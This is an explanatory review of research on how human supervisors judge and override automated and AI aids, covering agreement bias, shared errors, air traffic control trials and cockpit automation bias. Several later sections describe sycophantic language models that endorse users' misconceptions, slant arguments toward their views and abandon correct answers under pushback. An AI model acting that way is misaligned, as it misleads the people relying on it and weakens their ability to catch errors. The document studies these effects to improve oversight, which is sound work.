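| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's agreement | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |
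| 80% | 60% | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 |
| 60% | 80% | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 |
| 60% | 60% | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |

The adviser in the third row shares most of the participant's errors. It agrees slightly more often when the participant is wrong (83%) than when they are right (79%), so a participant who knew this should have become less confident whenever it agreed.

Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect. The result was similar when Pescetelli and Yeung analyzed only the question that asked how accurate each adviser was. Accurate advisers did shift participants' answers a little more, so participants had apparently noticed some difference in accuracy, but agreement had a larger effect on their answers.

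Feedback made participants take accuracy into account, and accuracy then affected their trust more than agreement did. But they still trusted advisers who agreed with them more than equally accurate advisers who agreed less, and feedback did not reliably reduce this effect. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people may give more weight to a trial that confirms their view than to one that contradicts it.

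People can judge an adviser better if they consider how sure they were of their own answers, instead of only counting agreements. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer should give a disagreeing adviser a 10% chance of being right, while someone who is 55% sure should give a 45% chance, and so should hold the disagreement against the adviser much less. Unlike someone who only counts agreements, a supervisor who weighs them this way can discover that an aid is better than they are, because a good aid will nearly always agree with them on the cases they are sure about.

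Pescetelli and Yeung looked for this kind of weighting in a third experiment, with 48 participants after exclusions. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. They differed only in when they agreed with correct answers. One agreed with 80% of the correct answers the participant was confident about and 60% of those the participant was unsure about. Another did the reverse, and the third agreed with 70% regardless of confidence.

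Without feedback, participants most trusted the adviser who agreed with their confident answers, though the difference was statistically clear only in comparison with the adviser whose agreement did not vary with confidence. With feedback, they trusted this first adviser least and preferred the one who agreed with correct answers they were unsure about. That adviser was also the most useful, since people gain little from hearing that they are right when they are already sure.

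Weighing agreement by confidence is therefore sensible, but it can mislead a supervisor who is confidently wrong. That supervisor will trust an aid much less for being right and much more for making the same mistake. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated this with two groups of artificial decision-makers who were equally accurate but leaned toward opposite answers. Each group came to trust its own members more when feedback was rare and the evidence weak, but not when feedback was regular.

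### When the adviser is a machine

The advisers in the dot experiments had human faces and voices, and people may judge software differently. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a machine-learning model. When participants had no information about the model's performance, their reliance depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This effect changed once they learned how well the model performed overall, and it also depended on how confident they were when they and the model disagreed. People seem to weigh a machine's agreement by their own confidence, much as they do with a human adviser.

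That confidence is a useful check only if it is independent of the aid. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that it partly comes from the aid. They asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and reported their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and expressed an average confidence of 80.4%.

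Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it. When they went back to working alone, their confidence stayed closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Some participants who had been more confident than the AI lost confidence, and some who had been less confident gained it. The shift was smaller among participants who learned after each prediction whether it was right. Li and colleagues also compared having the AI advise the participant, act as an equal partner, or make the decision while the participant watched. They found no significant difference between these, so watching an AI decide may be enough to change a supervisor's confidence.

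Only about 64% of the participants' own predictions were right. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. At the start, more accurate participants were also slightly more confident. That relationship was no longer detectable once the AI had been involved, which suggests that confidence had become a poorer guide to who was right.

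The experiment had no group that worked alone in all three stages, so practice may explain some of the change. A more confident supervisor may be too quick both to trust an aid that agrees and to reject one that disagrees. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly were more likely to reject its correct advice and less likely to accept its wrong advice. Borrowed confidence could therefore lead supervisors to override an aid when it is right, as well as to miss overrides when it is wrong.

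### Police officers and psychologists

Professionals have training and experience, so they have better grounds than a participant counting dots for judging an aid by whether it agrees with them. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers, who completed 294 short scenarios between them. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose one of two locations from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended a location.

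The researchers had interviewed police officers about which location they would normally prefer. For example, officers expect cash-machine robbery suspects to escape by the highway in a fast car, so a recommendation to wait near the highway matched their professional judgement, while a recommendation to wait at the other location went against it. Some recommendations included a short explanation, such as that robbery suspects often flee by the highway. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

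| Recommendation | Mean trust without explanation | Mean trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice that matched their own judgment more than contrary advice, by about 0.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect, although they may have helped slightly when the advice was contrary. Selten and colleagues write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought. This overstates the result, because average trust in contrary advice was still well above the scale's midpoint of 4.

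However, the true effect of disagreement may be larger than 0.4 points. The researchers used the interviews to decide which advice was contrary, rather than comparing each recommendation with a choice the officer had already made. Officers rated the matching advice as closer to their own judgement, but the difference was moderate, so some of them probably agreed with the supposedly contrary advice.

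Selten and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But an officer without this bias would also trust matching advice more. In the earlier example, where the person is right 70% of the time and the independent aid 90%, the aid was right in 95% of agreements and 79% of disagreements. Someone who knew those figures should trust the aid more when it agrees but still trust it considerably when it disagrees, which is roughly what the officers did. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot separate bias from sound reasoning. The dot experiments provide better evidence of bias, because participants favoured advisers who tended to agree with them even when feedback could have shown that others were just as accurate.

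Trust matters for overriding only if it changes what people do. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but this link only just reached statistical significance. It also does not prove that trust caused the choice, because an officer who had already decided to go to the recommended location might have given the recommendation a high trust rating for that reason.

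Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) report a similar pattern among psychologists in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*. They used written cases and a mock AI system for triage, the sorting of patients by the care they need. The psychologists trusted recommendations more and were more willing to accept them when the recommendations matched expert judgement. Acceptance is closer than trust to a supervisor's decision, because accepting a recommendation means not overriding it.

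Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, guidance on clinical reasoning and decision-making, warns that clinicians may accept an AI's output uncritically because it fits their intuition, even when there is evidence that they should not rely on it in that case. If an AI is unreliable for a certain kind of patient, for instance, its agreement gives the clinician unwarranted reassurance. The guidance also warns of the opposite mistake, rejecting advice without proper thought because it contradicts intuition.

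### Advice that fits a stereotype

An aid's advice can also match a supervisor's prejudice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) use the term selective adherence for when people follow advice more readily if it fits a stereotype of the person it concerns. In three studies, they asked people in the Netherlands to imagine that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score out of ten that predicted future performance. They were told that the score was 95% accurate. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human consultants.

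The score and the written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a favourable or mixed evaluation, while another had a better score but a poor evaluation. A participant who let the lowest-scoring teacher go was therefore following the score over the written evaluations.

In the first study, with 605 members of the public, only 11.5% did this when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. Most people overrode the score, and they deferred no more to the algorithm than to the consultants. But they could hardly have assumed that the score agreed with the written evaluations, because the two appeared side by side in a table.

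In the second study, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, depending on the participant. El Amrani is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. The third study repeated the test with civil servants. The table shows the share of participants of Dutch descent who followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

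| Participants and source of the score | Teacher with a Dutch name | Teacher with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc combined the results for the two sources of advice and found that 12.3% of the public followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% for the one with the Dutch name. They count this as evidence of selective adherence, but it is fairly weak because the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Most of the difference also came from people who believed that human experts had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the difference was one percentage point.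 The study was too small to establish whether the effect of the teacher's name really differed between the two sources.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to follow the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name. They were also less likely in general to follow an algorithm than to follow human experts. They took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had helped the tax authority single out families partly by nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination by algorithms, but say that members of a panel linked to the government may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced. If the scandal was the cause, supervisors can learn to distrust advice that fits a stereotype, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

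Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite experiments by Green and Chen, in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm's risk score more closely when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. This is clearer evidence that people selectively adhere to algorithms' advice, though these participants were not judges either.

### Errors that the supervisor and the aid share

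Whatever their motive, supervisors who look no further when an aid agrees with them will miss the errors they share with it. Suppose a supervisor who is right 70% of the time reviews 1,000 decisions by an aid, 900 of which are right. The supervisor first forms a view of each case and investigates further only if the aid disagrees. Suppose also, generously, that every investigation finds the right answer.

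If the errors are independent, the supervisor disagrees with 70 of the aid's 100 errors and corrects them all, leaving 30 errors and 970 correct cases. If an equally accurate aid errs only where the supervisor does, the supervisor agrees with all 100 errors and corrects none, so supervision cannot improve the results. The supervisor and this aid still disagree in 200 cases, but the aid is right in all of them, so overriding it without investigating would be a mistake each time.

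In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the tax authority's algorithm flagged applications for extra scrutiny, using nationality among other criteria, and officials then checked the flagged applications by hand, according to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. The authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority found discrimination both in the automated selection and in the officials' own investigations. The tax authority could not rely on its officials to correct the algorithm's bias, because they showed a similar bias themselves.

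Selten and colleagues draw the same conclusion about police officers. They may correct an AI's error when it conflicts with their experience, but they are unlikely to correct one that fits their biased judgement. They also won't readily accept an unbiased system's advice when it contradicts them.

*When two wrongs don't make a right* tested how pathologists respond to an aid that repeats a human error. In an online experiment, 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. Recommendations that mirrored a flawed human judgement were associated with closer alignment to the AI's advice, which the researchers interpret as false confirmation. Time pressure appeared to weaken this link. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants, but they were specialists doing a task from their own field.

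How often this matters depends on how much human and AI errors overlap. The formula for independent errors can be used to estimate the overlap, because any agreement above the rate it predicts must come from shared errors. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who used the AI as an adviser recorded a first answer before seeing its prediction, and the two matched in at least 69% of cases. With people right 64% of the time and the AI right 80%, independent errors would produce agreement in only 58% of cases.

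For agreement to reach 69%, participants must have shared about 63% of the AI's errors, rather than the 36% expected if their errors were independent. This estimate is rough because the 64% accuracy figure is an average over all participants and all three stages of the experiment. If the people who received advice were right 70% of the time, they would still have shared nearly half of the AI's errors, compared with 30% under independence. The errors probably overlap partly because the participants and the AI worked from the same kind of information, such as age, education and occupation. For example, both would probably predict a high income for a highly educated person who earns little.

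On other tasks, the errors of people and aids overlap much less. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, ChatGPT 3.5's errors were nearly unrelated to how hard people found the problems, so agreement between it and a competent person would have been good evidence that both were right. That model is now old, and a supervisor cannot assume that a newer one makes errors on the same problems.

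Language models may share human errors because they learn from human writing. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes a test of this by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier, who wrote a short clinical scenario for each of ten biases known to affect medical decisions. One is the framing effect, in which an operation seems more appealing with a 90% survival rate than with a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing. The models they tested showed human-like errors. A doctor who asked such a model about an operation described by its survival rate might find that it agreed because the same wording had influenced them both.

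However, a person and an AI can both be biased without making the same mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines a case in which their biases may be opposed. An AI trained on few examples of a rare outcome tends to favour the common one. People often show base rate neglect, meaning they give too little weight to how common an outcome is, and this can lead them to expect a rare disease too readily. If a doctor suspects a rare disease and the AI does not, the disagreement gives the doctor a reason to look again, whichever of them is right. An aid trained on the doctor's own past diagnoses would be less likely to provide that warning.

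## What happens when the aid is built to agree with its supervisor?

Some designers have built aids to make decisions the way their supervisors do. Air traffic controllers have often rejected software that suggests how to keep aircraft apart, and one likely reason is that it solves the problem differently from them. It might always pick the shortest route when the controller would rather turn one aircraft behind the other. In the doctoral thesis *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) defines the title term as how closely an aid's apparent way of solving problems matches the individual user's.

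Earlier projects built aids around rules that controllers commonly follow, but they could not guarantee that an aid would choose the same solution as a particular controller. MUFASA, a European research project, avoided this problem by replaying controllers' own solutions to them and presenting these as a machine's.

### Controllers who judged their own solutions

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) first reported the MUFASA experiment, in which 16 professional air traffic controllers from Shannon, Ireland, began by solving conflicts by hand. In a conflict, two aircraft at the same altitude will pass within five nautical miles of each other unless somebody acts. About three weeks later, the controllers handled the same traffic with a supposed automated aid, which suggested a new heading or speed for one of the aircraft. They had 15 seconds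 to accept or reject each suggestion.

Half of the suggestions followed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently but safely. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| Measure | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
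|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were statistically significant. The controllers responded about a second faster to matching suggestions, but the experiment cannot show why. They may have checked a familiar solution less carefully, or checked it just as well in less time.

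Heavy traffic raised acceptance about as much as a match did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quieter ones. Westin suspects they did not fully evaluate the suggestions under time pressure. It made no detectable difference whether a suggestion lapsed after 15 seconds or took effect unless the controller vetoed it, probably because controllers nearly always answered in time.

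Every suggestion in the experiment would have solved the conflict, and the researchers had told the controllers this, so none of the extra acceptances was a missed override. Matching the controllers' own solutions made them more willing to accept good advice, but the experiment did not test whether it would also make them accept bad advice. Testing that would require replaying solutions that had failed.

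Controllers also rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions (25%) that came from their own solutions. (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, reports 61 rejections.) The researchers had expected some resistance to a machine, but not that controllers would reject their own solutions so often.

### Looking for the reason in Sweden

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a 2015 follow-up, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations: that controllers solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, that they distrust machines, and that the display had not shown them why a suggestion made sense. Fourteen Swedish controllers solved one conflict by hand four times, with other scenarios in between, and later received suggestions for it.

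Nine of the 14 were trainees. They accepted 14 of 18 matching suggestions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 others (66.7%). This difference resembles the Irish result, but it was not statistically significant and amounts to only two acceptances.

The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of their 20 suggestions, and the one they rejected was a match. With acceptance this high, matching could not have raised it much. Two of the five said they had accepted suggestions they did not agree with, and one participant commented that there was "no reason to distrust them". These controllers were deferring to the aid, not assuming that it agreed with them. Their deference was reasonable, because the researchers had again promised that every suggestion would work.

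To test whether controllers distrust machines, the researchers told the experienced group that some suggestions came from another controller and others from automation. Acceptance hardly differed, at ten out of ten for the supposed colleague and nine out of ten for the supposed machine. In questionnaires, however, the controllers leaned toward the human source, most strongly when asked whose solutions were more like their own, even though the solutions were the same. If that result held up in a larger group, it would mean that people's sense of agreement depends partly on where they think the advice comes from.

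The trainees tried two displays and found one much better for understanding why the aid suggested a solution, but they accepted the same share of suggestions with both.

The evidence for inconsistency is better, though it depends on what counts as the same solution. Ten of the 14 controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one of four definitions, and all 14 did so at least three times. For example, seven turned their chosen aircraft behind the other one at least three times out of four, and four turned it in front as often. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. In Westin's fuller analysis, controllers were consistent about the general approach but not about details such as the direction or size of a turn. A replay could therefore match a controller's usual approach and still differ from what that controller would do today.

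Controllers also described their own habits poorly. Seven of them consistently solved one conflict by having a particular aircraft pass behind the other. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve it, nobody chose that solution, and four chose the reverse. Supervisors who expect an aid to decide as they would may therefore be wrong about how they would decide.

This evidence does not establish why the Irish controllers rejected their own solutions. Five experienced controllers and nine trainees are too few to rule out distrust or the display as a cause, and the matching suggestions in Sweden were mostly averages of a controller's habits instead of exact replays. Inconsistency is the most plausible explanation because the researchers observed it directly. It also limits what any matching aid can achieve, since an aid cannot always agree with a person whose own choices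 vary.

### Personal models in MAHALO

MAHALO, a later European project, tried to use machine learning to produce advice that matched controllers' own solutions. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, most with many years of experience. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and suggested headings when two aircraft were in conflict. They could accept a suggestion, adjust it or, in Sweden, reject it.

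The suggestions came from three models. A personal model imitated the individual controller, a group model imitated the controllers as a whole, and an optimised model was designed to keep aircraft safely separated with little detour, regardless of the controllers' preferences. The researchers also varied transparency, meaning how much the display revealed about the reasons for a suggestion. Controllers saw the suggested heading alone, the heading with a diagram of the headings that other traffic ruled out, or the heading with both the diagram and a written explanation.

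| Site and conflict | Which suggestions controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised, ahead of personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

Matching appeared to help in Sweden but not in Italy. However, the personal models did not capture individual controllers' preferences very well. The researchers did not have enough data to train a model for each controller, so they built the models from patterns in the six solutions each controller had given to a conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised suggestions as closer to their own preferences than the personal ones.

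The optimised models differed between the sites too. In Italy, the model acted early and aimed to keep the aircraft about seven nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it acted later and aimed for more than ten. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised model's target tended to respond better to its suggestions. In the second Italian conflict, when the display gave the full explanation, the half of the group whose margins were closer to the target typically left the distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. These comparisons are tentative because Westin and colleagues made many of them, on groups of seven or nine people, and a few would probably look significant by chance.

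Transparency had no overall effect on how controllers responded. The explanations stated the model's target distance, which made it easier for controllers to see whether it matched their own. Controllers who wanted the same distance responded at least as favourably as before, while those who wanted a different one tended to respond less favourably. Lower acceptance could then be a good sign, because supervisors have to notice a difference before they can weigh it.

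Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, drew design guidelines from these trials. They sort aids by transparency and by match to the user. An aid that matches its user but does not explain itself is "Confusing AI", which the user supposedly describes as "doing the right thing" for unknown reasons. They conclude that this combination worked best, and that an aid need not be transparent as long as it does the right thing. But they equate the right thing with what the controller would do. If the controller is wrong, such an aid will make the same mistake and give no reasons that could expose it.

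Elsewhere, Cocchioni and colleagues are more cautious, warning that imitating one controller could make the whole system perform worse. They recommend testing personalised aids against independent measures of performance. They think an aid should aim mainly for the best solution rather than a complete match with the controller, take the controller's preferences into account where it can, and explain any departure from them.

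### Reducing the match as trust grows

At the end of the Swedish follow-up, Westin and colleagues suggest that a new aid should at first closely match the controller's habits, because controllers may not use an aid until they trust it, and that trust may only come with use. As the controller comes to trust and use the aid, it would gradually depart from those habits and suggest better solutions, which would train the controller.

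This could work where several solutions are safe and people mainly need time to get used to the machine. But trust gained by matching the supervisor's choices is not evidence that the aid performs well when it departs from them. Westin recognises this as an ethical problem, because a matching aid can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. Westin and colleagues also accept the objection that such an aid will sometimes reproduce human errors, which a supervisor who is reassured by agreement is unlikely to catch.

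Switching an aid from matching a controller's decisions to differing from them carries its own risk. Suppose an aid has agreed with a controller in 19 cases out of 20, and the controller now checks only one suggestion in ten. The aid then starts to differ in one case out of four. On average, 40 suggestions will go by before a check reveals a difference, and the controller would have decided about ten of them differently. This does no harm if the new suggestions are better, but if some are wrong, the controller will miss overrides because they still expect the aid to agree as often as it used to.

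No study described here has tested the proposal. MAHALO compared models with different degrees of match but did not lower the match over time. Westin and colleagues note that personal aids might also complicate teamwork, because a controller who takes over a colleague's traffic has to understand what the colleague was doing and why.

### Agreement produced by training

A language model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to adopt the view its user has expressed, without anyone having designed it to. Developers commonly train these models on people's ratings of their answers, and people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company traced the problem to a new training signal based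 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A sycophantic model needs only a hint of what its user thinks, whereas the aids in the air traffic experiments needed a record of how each controller worked. The same model can therefore agree with two supervisors who hold opposite views of the same case.

An aid built to agree can also pass a user's errors back as advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then again after discussing them with GPT-4o. Their first lists contained an average of 2.2 items that experts had left out of their top six. The model tended to recommend more of these items when a participant's list contained more of them, and participants whose errors reappeared in its advice finished with worse rankings.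 The cause may be language models' tendency to repeat whatever is already in the conversation rather than a tendency to please users, but the user receives the same false confirmation either way.

Bo and colleagues tested the effect of agreement more directly by varying how much a chatbot agreed with its users. They asked 24 undergraduates, all beginners in machine learning, to repair two faulty prediction models, each with four planted errors. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one task and a less sycophantic one for the other. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong. The highly sycophantic chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them, but the researchers tried to make the two behave alike in other ways.

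Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5%, which was not distinguishable from none, with the sycophantic one. A similar share of their questions were misconceived in both tasks, and they relied on the chatbots to a similar extent, but they spent much more of their time following unhelpful advice with the sycophantic chatbot. One student asked a misconceived question, received code that had nothing to do with the real fault, spent several rounds trying to make it run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

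The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between them. However, the experiment exaggerates the contrast with everyday use, because a hidden component with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions. The less sycophantic chatbot could therefore correct errors that an ordinary one might have missed.

### How agreement raises confidence without adding information

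An agreeable model can mislead even a person who reasons well. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how this happens when a model chooses examples that fit the user's current belief and the user takes them for a fair sample.

Suppose someone is trying to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The true rule is "any even numbers", but the person thinks "even numbers that rise by two" is just as likely. Imagine that 1,000 sequences fit the broad rule and ten of these also fit the narrow one. A random example of the true rule would have a 99% chance of ruling out the narrow rule. Now suppose the person mentions the narrow rule and a chatbot picks 8-10-12 to fit it. The person doesn't know how the chatbot chose the example and treats it as random. A random example would have a one in ten chance of being 8-10-12 under the narrow rule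 and a one in 1,000 chance under the broad one. From these odds, the person would correctly calculate that they should be 99% sure of the narrow rule, even though it is wrong.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the other two.

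| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To support the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one instructed to support people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, but they also became much less confident. Their lower confidence was mostly justified, because about 70% of them were still wrong.

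The puzzle is artificial, and the chatbot may have assumed that people who state a guess want to see examples of it. But a supervisor can easily make the same kind of request. A manager who suspects a supplier of fraud and asks an AI agent for suspicious invoices will probably get some, but will learn little from them about what the supplier's invoices are generally like.

### Better than no adviser, worse than an independent one

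The largest of these experiments, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a sycophantic model can still improve people's decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions from economics, such as how to invest money, how much to give away and what the stock market would do. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, others after a chat with an ordinary model, and the rest after a chat with a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

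The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who chatted with it than among those who decided alone. The gap would have grown if the model had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version also narrowed the gap, but by less. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82.3% had expected the chats to drive people apart.

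This is probably because even a biased chat gave people facts and counterarguments they had not considered. The gap shrank more when the model raised a greater share of opposing arguments. People may also discount flattery once they are used to it, since those who used AI at least weekly were swayed less by their original leaning.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic model with no adviser. Bo and colleagues compared one with a model that corrected mistakes, while Batista and Griffiths compared one with examples chosen regardless of the user's guess. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared one with a less agreeable model. In its live experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to the sycophantic model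 scored about one point higher on believing they were in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship, than those who talked to the less agreeable one.

Together, the results suggest that a sycophantic adviser can be better than none but worse than an independent one. The comparison with an independent adviser matters more for a supervisor who wants to use an AI's agreement as a check. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also became more confident in their decisions, even though the model had slanted its arguments toward what they already thought.

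### Users' ratings and the effect of pushing back

People do not necessarily favor the model that would serve them best. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no such instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed political questions with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

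Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the version without instructions. But the final emails were about equally good in every group, and people changed their opinions about equally often, although those who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose some confidence. Making the model more sycophantic did not raise its ratings above those of the ordinary model, and participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic model less useful than the ordinary one. Developers may therefore have little to gain from making models even more agreeable, though they may still lose approval by making them less so.

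Naveed and Fain also had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the models' answers to factual questions and argue for different ones. Under this pressure, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. A supervisor who wrongly objects to a correct answer may therefore soon get the model to agree, which makes the mistaken override look like a correction.

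## When do supervisors miss an override that was needed?

A log of accepted decisions does not show whether a supervisor missed an override because they assumed the system agreed with them, deferred to it, or weren't paying attention. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to find out what the supervisor expected before seeing the decision, what they looked at, and what they had understood when they accepted it. Researchers often record what people looked at and sometimes test what they understood, but none of the experiments below asked people in advance what they expected the system to decide.

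### Following a prompt past a correct gauge

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment, since the design and error rates match.

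Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Over eight flights, 100 events required a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do, and the other half had only the map and gauges. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but could make mistakes, and that the map and gauges were always right.

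The aid failed to announce six events. In six others, it recommended something that the map or the gauges contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

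The missed events are omission errors, and the wrong recommendations that students followed are commission errors. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong recommendations, and only one followed none. The group with the aid still did better overall because the aid was usually right and helped them with the other 88 events, so relying on it was reasonable most of the time. But they could have kept that benefit and avoided the errors by glancing at instruments they knew to be perfect.

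The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that 82% of its recommendations were correct, when 94% were, so an inflated opinion of the aid cannot explain why they followed it. Students who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). Perhaps they stopped watching the gauges because they thought that was the aid's job, although people who had stopped watching for some other reason might have given the same answer.

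Aviation Today lists several explanations from Skitka and colleagues. People take the path of least mental effort, they work less hard when they share a task, they feel less responsible for it, and they tend to obey authority, which a computer can seem to have. The first three would make a supervisor inattentive, and the last would make them defer to the aid. Assumed agreement explains the commission errors poorly, because a student who has not looked at a gauge has no opinion about it for the aid to match. It may explain the omission errors better, if students took the lack of an alert to mean that they would have found nothing wrong themselves, but the researchers did not ask about this.

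Experienced pilots made similar errors. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, also described by Aviation Today, airline-style displays gave them a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer. Their answers do not show whether they had overlooked the other indicators or had seen them and still believed the warning.

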